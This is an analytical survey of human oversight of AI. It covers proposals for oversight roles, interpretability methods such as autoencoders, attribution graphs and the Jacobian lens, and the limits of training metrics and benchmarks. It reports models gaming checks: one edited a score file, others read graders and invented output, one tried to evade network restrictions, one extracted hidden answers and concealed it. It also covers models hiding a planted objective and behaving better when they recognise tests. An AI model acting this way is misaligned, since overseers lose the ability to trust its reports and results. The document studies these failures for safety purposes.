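Green also opposes letting government algorithms run unsupervised. He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much the decision depends on discretion and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, open tests. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In mixed cases, people would decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows that it improves their decisions.

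If its plan relies on human overseers, the agency would have to show that they can do the job. Green suggests experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council decides after a public discussion. Under Green's rule, the Wisconsin courts would have needed evidence that COMPAS improves judges' sentencing before using it on any defendant.

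Part of this dispute is over what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term only for a person's judgement about a specific output, while Gaube and colleagues would also apply it to some of what he proposes.

Johann Laux (2023) builds on Green's proposal with an idea from democratic theory, that people can trust institutions more safely when the rules assume that office-holders may fail. He distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from auditors and reviewers, who can only correct it afterwards. Both may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux offers six principles for designing their roles:

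- Justification: whoever introduces a system gives reasons for using it and evidence that its overseers are competent.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they are less tempted to please a developer in the hope of further work.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which limits the damage that one biased or corrupt person can do.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body has unchecked power, and others are skilled enough to challenge it.
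- Justiciability and accountability: people can complain, appeal or go to court when oversight fails them.
- Transparency: the public can find out how overseers work, how well they perform and whether they use AI themselves.

Some of these principles conflict. For example, an auditor who has to move on after a few years has less time to learn how a system fails. Groups can also amplify a mistake instead of correcting it. Laux observes that the AI Act's requirement that two people check biometric matches may guard against bad motives, but a third would be needed for the group to judge more accurately than its members. Even then, as with panels of model judges, extra people help only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

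Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, focuses more on how people work together than on formal roles. She argues that professionals' expertise comes from their dealings with others, so their ability to oversee a system does too. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow might normally ask a colleague, but a tool that reports a score of 0.91 can make the question seem settled. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. She thinks oversight depends on professionals' relationships with one another, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. Radiologists could, for example, help developers to choose training data and monitor the model.

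A radiologist who talks to colleagues will plausibly notice more, but Banks offers a theory without testing it. Colleagues who all use the same tool may also come to share its blind spots.

Institutions can also trust passively. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, described a risk assessment system in Washington, D.C., that had been in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. People had long assumed it had been rigorously validated. A council that approves an agency's report because the last ten were fine would make the same mistake as a radiologist who signs diagnoses without reading them, and the council's mistake would affect far more people.

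### The last chance to stop an injustice

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) goes further and argues against human oversight altogether. He holds that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore AI advice when it would help them most. In his view, decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the AI, as Odysseus bound himself to the mast. Ignoring useful advice is the opposite of complacency. Both failings may well occur, but their remedies conflict, because a rule that stops people from overriding good advice also stops them from rejecting bad advice.

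The main objection to removing the individual overseer is that she may be the last person who can prevent a particular injustice. Suppose a benefits agency's model recommends stopping a man's payments because he missed three appointments. He was in hospital, but the system has no field for that. A caseworker who reads his letter can stop the decision the same day. An audit might show months later that the model treats sick people badly, and an appeal might restore his payments after he has lost his flat. If nobody has the authority to overrule the model, he can lose his income even though every official followed the rules.

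Much of the reasoning for this objection comes from Green, who argues that algorithms apply rules fixed in advance and can't adapt to unusual circumstances, whereas public agencies owe part of their legitimacy to their ability to adapt. Unlike Himmelreich, Green would therefore keep people in charge of decisions that need a lot of discretion.

However, a caseworker who can excuse a missed appointment can also cut off someone she dislikes. To find out whether its staff prevent more injustices than they cause, the agency would have to examine a sample of their overrides, both lenient and harsh, and of the recommendations they accepted. An overseer who approves everything unread prevents nothing, so the objection supports giving someone the time, information and authority to look into a case, but it doesn't require a signature on every decision. The agency could warn people before it stops their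 payments and let them reach a caseworker who can halt the process, which would avoid some of the delay that Green criticises in reviews after the event.

### Where the four views part

The dispute between the four views turns largely on five questions of fact:

1. Can researchers read large models well enough for a demand for understanding to be something other than a ban on using them?
2. Do tests and training measurements predict how a model will behave in use, so that a good record can replace an account of its reasons?
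3. Do people notice when a system is wrong, or do they approve its errors along with everything else?
4. Do people trust checking tools too readily, so that passive trust merely moves from the model to the tool that checks it?
5. Can better working arrangements keep overseers attentive, or would human oversight give false assurance however organisations arranged it?

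## Whether the inside of a large model can be read well enough

Suppose a doctor asks a language model which symptom to check next in a pregnant patient. A description of the model's inner workings would help her oversee it only if the description is faithful, meaning that the steps it lists produced the answer. It would also have to cover the behaviour she is worried about, since knowing how the model handles grammar won't help her judge its medical advice. And because the description comes from a tool that can err, she needs a way to tell when it is wrong, or she would trust the tool as passively as she might have trusted the model.

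Researchers can now meet these requirements some of the time. If accountability requires understanding, they will have to meet them routinely, because the most capable language models are not built to be interpretable.

### Splitting activations into features

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). These usually can't be interpreted one neuron at a time, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, mention one likely reason, called superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts can't each have their own neuron.

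A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It splits the activations into features, patterns of activity that often match something a person can name, such as "pregnancy" or "Texas". It has far more features than the layer has neurons, but it is trained to use only a few at a time. From the list of activations *x*, it computes the feature strengths *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and then rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *Df* + *c*. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*Σ*f*ᵢ as small as possible. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by reading passages that activate it.

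Even if an autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations well, the features it finds may not be the ones the model uses. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, "pregnancy" might be the direction (1, 0), "headache" (0, 1) and "high blood pressure" (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can then rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of pregnancy and 4 of headache, or from 5 units of high blood pressure. Training favours the second answer because its units add up to 5 instead of 7, even if the model had in fact combined pregnancy and headache.

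Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with those a sparse autoencoder finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may be harder or easier to analyze than a language model's activations, but the result is a good reason to test a feature's label before accepting it.

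### Tracing one diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company developed. One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". The answer is sensible because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight.

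To find the features involved, they used a cross-layer transcoder. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of the model's neurons instead of rebuilding the activations it reads, so researchers can substitute it for the neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls the result a replacement model. This one had 30 million features, and several that respond to discussions of preeclampsia were active even though the word didn't appear in the prompt.

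The researchers then built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on this one prompt. Each arrow runs from one feature to another, and its weight is roughly the first feature's activity multiplied by how much a small increase in that activity would change the second. The researchers removed the weak arrows and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, the patient's pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by her blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then promoted "visual disturbances". A weaker set of features represented an alternative diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

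This was only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model and ran the prompt again. The features for related symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis.

This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the answer. It would also give the doctor something to dispute. If the blood pressure reading came from a faulty cuff, for instance, she would know the mistake mattered. But Lindsey and colleagues stress that the case was simple, with textbook symptoms, and that it doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

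Another of their cases was less clear. A man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question is excellent for telling heart failure from a blocked blood supply to the heart, but the graph didn't show whether the model had weighed the two against each other.

Interventions can also mislead. In some of the other experiments, the researchers had to push features far beyond their usual strength to change the output. This suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism, and a change produced this way is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

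### How much of the model the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model computed.

An account can also be correct and still leave out another route to the same answer. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which confirmed that Texas was an intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Someone who knew only about the two-step route might wrongly expect the model to use it for every city.

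One gap in the graphs was attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text. The graphs took attention as given, so they couldn't explain why the model drew on one part of a prompt rather than another. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain this.

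Time is a more practical limit. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually understands a graph within one or two hours when the method works, and that testing it can take longer. No doctor could do this for every patient, so the method is better suited to investigating an incident or auditing a model before release.

The main problem for an audit is what to conclude when the tools find nothing. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that their method would detect such a goal 30% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.90), or about 7%. If their method detected 90% of such goals, the chance would fall to about 1%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but Lindsey and colleagues think it very likely that their method would miss the computation that mattered for safety. They say a search that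 finds nothing should change an auditor's mind only slightly.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test detection methods by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents claiming that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Teams who didn't know the model's objective then investigated it. Those with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only converse with the model did not. But since the successful teams could also search the training data, their success doesn't establish how much interpretability contributed.

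Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with attribution graphs. They found a feature for the supposed biases that was active in all 100 short chats, but in only one when they presented the same text without the chat format. The model also tended to add an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

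When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, however, the model produced the answer "chocolate" mostly through paths that didn't involve the bias features. Training had apparently made this habit partly automatic. An auditor who removed the bias features and declared the model repaired might therefore leave some of the bad behaviour in place.

These results are encouraging, but Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective before they looked, so they could recognise the relevant features more easily. A goal that arose by accident might be harder to find, since no document would describe it.

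### When a simpler tool does better

Researchers who already know what they are looking for may not need features. They can train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to decide whether some property is present. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well such probes and sparse autoencoders detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind to see whether the detectors generalized.

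The linear probes were nearly perfect on both. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that combined about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new kind of request. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they were applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Because of these results and similar ones from others, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

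The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A detector could have learned these instead of harmful intent, much as the wolf classifier learned to detect snow. But this advantage may be small. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods gave similar results when used to look for misleading patterns and poor data.

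Interpretability researchers can trust their own tools too readily. In the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers admit they were "initially tricked by promising results". The improvements from sparse autoencoders disappeared once they found a strong, simpler method to compare with. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, and less patient researchers might have published the first result.

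These findings count against sparse autoencoders as detectors more than against interpretability as a whole. A linear probe also reads the inside of the model, and takes little enough computation to run on every request. However, it needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and it doesn't explain its results. It could warn a hospital that a user probably intends harm, but it couldn't reveal a goal that nobody had thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues value their method mainly because it can find mechanisms they would not have guessed.

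### Words that the model has not written

The Jacobian lens is a newer tool that takes less compute than an attribution graph and doesn't need labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, it lists words that the current activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

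To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations *h* at layer *ℓ* affects the activations at the last layer. They averaged this effect over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(last layer)/∂*h*(layer *ℓ*)

To read a layer, they multiply its activations by *J*ₗ and apply the model's usual final step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Averaging over prompts helps separate what the activations generally lead the model to say from how the model happened to use them in one text.

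Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered "8", and the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The pattern that the lens read as "spider" was therefore a step towards the answer.

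Anthropic also used the lens in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Researchers had asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. An overseer who saw only the better score could have missed the deception, though she could also have found it by checking the file.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model with the planted objective, and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words even when the user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. This is impressive, but they knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them in a list with "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and might not have found them suspicious.

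The lens can detect only concepts that have a single token, and some of its readings make no sense. It also misses much of what the model does. According to Anthropic, the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and well-practised tasks such as writing fluent Spanish hardly depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit might likewise become so automatic that the lens no longer detects it. They recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for review, but don't claim that it is enough on its own to monitor a model.

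Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour than for confirming them. He also expects it to miss important things and raise false alarms, but adds that almost no existing interpretability technique is reliable by that standard.

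### Chain of thought as a second window

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor can read it without special tools. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to notice misbehaviour. It can be monitorable without being completely faithful, because one revealing sentence may be enough to alert the reader to misbehaviour.

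There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. A model can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token. Nanda points out that on hard tasks it therefore has to write down intermediate results and build on them. He also thinks monitoring this reasoning will not work forever, because larger models can do more between tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues compared what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with what their graphs showed. To find the square root of 0.64, the model used the square root of 64, as it claimed. In another problem it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. The user said he had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5.

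The researchers could have caught this without the graph. They also changed the answer the user suggested, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. An overseer could run the same test by asking a question twice with different hints. But she would have to suspect the hint first, and in real work the misleading influence may be harder to guess.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models trained to reason step by step often relied on a hint in the question without mentioning it. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. An organisation that relies on reading a model's reasoning would therefore have to check again with each new model how much it can learn that way.

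Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, would rely less on the model's own account and more on cross-examining it, as people do with one another. A doctor could ask the model whether it would still suggest preeclampsia if the patient's blood pressure were normal. But they concede that a system could pass this questioning and still be unreliable or deceptive.

### What partial understanding is good for

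In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people need to understand AI models before the models become far more powerful. Nanda argued the following month that interpretability will not reliably find deception and should be one safeguard among several. These positions are partly compatible, since interpretability can be worth developing urgently even if nobody should rely on it alone, but they differ over how much it could eventually guarantee.

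The evidence so far favours Nanda. The Jacobian lens is a real advance on the tools of 2025, but its inventors make no stronger claim for it than he does. Most of the impressive results also come from cases where researchers knew roughly what they would find. Amodei could fairly reply that the field is young and that two years ago nobody could have traced the preeclampsia answer.

Combining safeguards helps only if they miss different things, as with panels of model judges. The lens shows words a model is inclined to produce, and the chain of thought shows what it actually writes, so both could miss an automatic habit that is never put into words.

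For now, a law that required a faithful account of every decision would in effect ban large language models from the work it covered. A more modest law could require developers to search a model's internals before release and investigate serious errors afterwards. That would catch some problems, but a hospital could not treat a search that found no hidden goals as proof that the model was safe.

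## Whether training measurements and tests show how a model will behave

A search of a model's internals can miss a lot, so developers also measure the model during training, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. These checks predict behaviour only while what they measure stays correlated with what people want from the model, and training can break that correlation.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it can miss |
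|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out data | errors on examples kept out of training | behaviour on inputs unlike those examples |
| Reward curve | the average score of the model's outputs as training proceeds | outputs that earn the score without deserving it |
| Checkpoint evaluations | test results for versions saved during training | behaviour the tests don't cover |
| Transcript searches | signs of cheating in the records of training | cheating that looks like honest work |
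| Drift monitoring | changes in behaviour after release | faults present from the start |

Suppose a developer wants to improve a hospital's model for answering patients. Pharmacists can't read every reply the model writes in training, so they compare some pairs of replies, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model scores the preferred reply *r*₁ and the other *r*₂, it predicts the pharmacists' choice with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), and the loss is −ln *p*. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred reply scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

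The developer sets aside a tenth of the comparisons and computes the average loss on them. A low loss means the reward model usually agrees with the pharmacists about replies like these, but the model will write different replies once training begins.

### When the score rises and quality falls

The developer now trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, and its scores rise. This doesn't establish that the replies are better. If the pharmacists tended to prefer thorough replies, the reward model may have learned to reward length, and the language model may then learn to pad its replies.

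Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far score and quality can diverge. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people:

1. The stand-in judged 100,000 pairs of replies.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these judgements and kept the rest to measure the loss.
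3. They optimised a language model to score well with one of the smaller reward models.
4. They had the stand-in score the resulting replies.

The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation, and it illustrates Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The simpler of their two methods is best-of-*n* sampling. The language model writes *n* replies to a question, and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger *n* moves the chosen replies further from the model's usual ones, by a distance *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*). Gao and colleagues found that true quality, as the stand-in judged it, changes by *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. True quality therefore peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). The figures below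 use invented values, *α* = 1.2 and *β* = 0.3, and assume that the reward model's own score rises by 1.2*d*.

| Replies to choose from | Gain in the reward model's score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 2.41 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 1.14 |
| 60,000 | 3.80 | 0.79 |

A developer who saw only the reward model's score would choose from 60,000 replies rather than 10 and get worse answers. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula from runs with up to 1,000 replies and confirmed it in a run with 60,000.

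Simple noise in the reward model would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose its score were the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Quality would then keep rising with the score, by one point on average for every two points of score. A likely explanation for the fall is that strong selection reaches replies unlike any in the comparisons the reward model was trained on, where its scores are a poor guide to quality.

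The models in this experiment are old, and the "true" score came from another model. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), more data raised the peak, but only roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement takes many times more comparisons than the last.

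The developer could ask the pharmacists to rate fresh replies at intervals and stop training when their ratings stop improving. That would detect the peak, but the pharmacists would have to do some of the reading that the reward model was meant to spare them.

### Cheating for reward

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Padding a reply is a mild form, but models that can reason and use tools have found more blatant ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of task in which they could score well by cheating. In one task, models had to summarize an article whose file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answer, and invented a summary.

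All the leading models the researchers tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever earns reward. The later version cheated more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, but an overseer faces more cheating either way. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task reduced the cheating but did not end it.

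A reward curve doesn't separate honest successes from dishonest ones, so developers also search the training transcripts. *Reward Hacking*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts of its Claude Mythos Preview model with tools that produce summaries of summaries. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 5% chance of finding an attempt.

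A machine search is therefore sensible, but these rates cover only the cheating that the tools found. A search of transcripts can also miss motives that the model never states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded, and reports preliminary evidence that it sometimes took account of a grader without writing about it. Anthropic judged the effects on behaviour to be modest.

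### Saved versions and changes after release

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and test several of them. When Anthropic assesses dangerous capabilities, it considers the trend across snapshots as well as the results of the versions it might release. A trend can give early warning that a capability is developing. But running the same tests on every snapshot leaves the same gaps each time. Most of the results in the Opus 4.8 system card also come from the final snapshot.

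After release, the supplier may update the model or patients may start asking different questions. To detect a change in the model, the hospital could send it the same 500 questions every month and count the bad replies. If the normal rate is 2%, it should expect about 10. Even without any change, the count would reach 16 or more in about one month out of 20, so the hospital would need more questions or several months of results to detect a small change. It would also have to sample real conversations, because a fixed list can't reveal problems with questions that nobody thought to include.

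### Flawed tests

A test result is only as reliable as the method used to score it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time a standard measure of how well models write code. Each problem comes from a real fault that programmers had already fixed. The model receives a description of the fault and writes a repair, which must pass tests the model can't see. Three experts reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024.

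OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions.

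That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score just under 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. The benchmark could therefore underestimate a model's ability on some problems and overestimate it on others.

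OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, adopted it for its public dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's recommendation.

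If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The model may also have copied some solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

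In the second audit, the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. They judged 249 of them broken, so the flags were mostly right, but nobody reports a similar human review of the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

Mathematics benchmarks have had similar flaws. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An update a month later addressed errors in 42%. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

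According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. A flawed test may therefore still show which of two models is better, but it is much less useful to a hospital or regulator that needs to know whether either is good enough.

### One model, three results

Even with a sound answer key, testers have to decide what counts as success. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

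METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
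| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for measuring what a model achieves within the rules. But a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it honestly, so this method can underestimate its ability. Excluding attempts that involve cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and pushes the estimate beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

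METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than a successful measurement would be. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

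METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, because it thinks more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR adds that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Good results would then be hard to interpret without access to the developer's internal systems.

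### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave better in tests than in real use. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 10% of real conversations but in only 2% of conversations it identifies as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would then measure a rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. More test questions would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 10%, so the rule of three does not correct for this error.

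Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. However, *EvalDetectBench* asked the models directly, and a model that can answer when asked may not consider the question unprompted, or may not behave differently if it does.

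Some models mention unprompted that they might be in a test. In one experimental training run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, the rate at which a model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This is a particular problem for checkpoint evaluations, because if a model becomes more likely to recognise the tests at each checkpoint, it may be behaving better partly because it knows it is being watched.

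Counting how often models mention being tested is also an incomplete check. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, but a simple probe of the models' activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The probe's readings hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test, so a model's activations may still mark a prompt as a test when its output doesn't mention one.

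Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which voicing this awareness had little effect on open reasoning models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. They also cite experiments in which models were less likely to break rules covertly when they reasoned about being evaluated. Researchers often investigate the effect by suppressing the activity associated with awareness, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found neurons involved in both awareness and refusal. Suppressing them might change refusals directly, which makes such experiments harder to interpret.

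Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a simulation than in real use, because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. Testers therefore can't assume that real behaviour is worse and adjust the result by a fixed amount.

Monitoring for drift, or changes in a model's tendencies, has the same weakness if it uses recognisable test questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes evaluation awareness as a blind spot of every instrument based on behaviour. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced awareness of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Declining was probably more useful than publishing a good score that nobody could interpret.

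### What the audits can repair

Defenders of testing can fairly point out that auditors found and published the errors in these benchmarks. Epoch AI corrected its problems within weeks of announcing them, and OpenAI notes that better models now make flaws easier to find. A benchmark with an open record of corrections is easier to check than most expert opinion. The reliabilists never claimed that tests need no checking, so on this reading the audits support their view.

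But people had relied on the scores in the meantime. Three experts had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet it was in use for 18 months before the audit. OpenAI recommended its successor before discovering that this was badly flawed too. The scores also mattered for more than publicity, since OpenAI describes tracking progress in coding as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The audits don't show that the errors led to a wrong decision about safety, but anyone who used the scores was relying on weaker evidence than it appeared.

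The audits were also better at finding some errors than others. The first examined only problems that a model had often failed, so it could not show how many wrong repairs had passed the tests on other problems. In the second, human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review did so in 4.1%. Errors that make a model look too good may matter most for safety, and they are easy to overlook because no failure prompts anyone to investigate.

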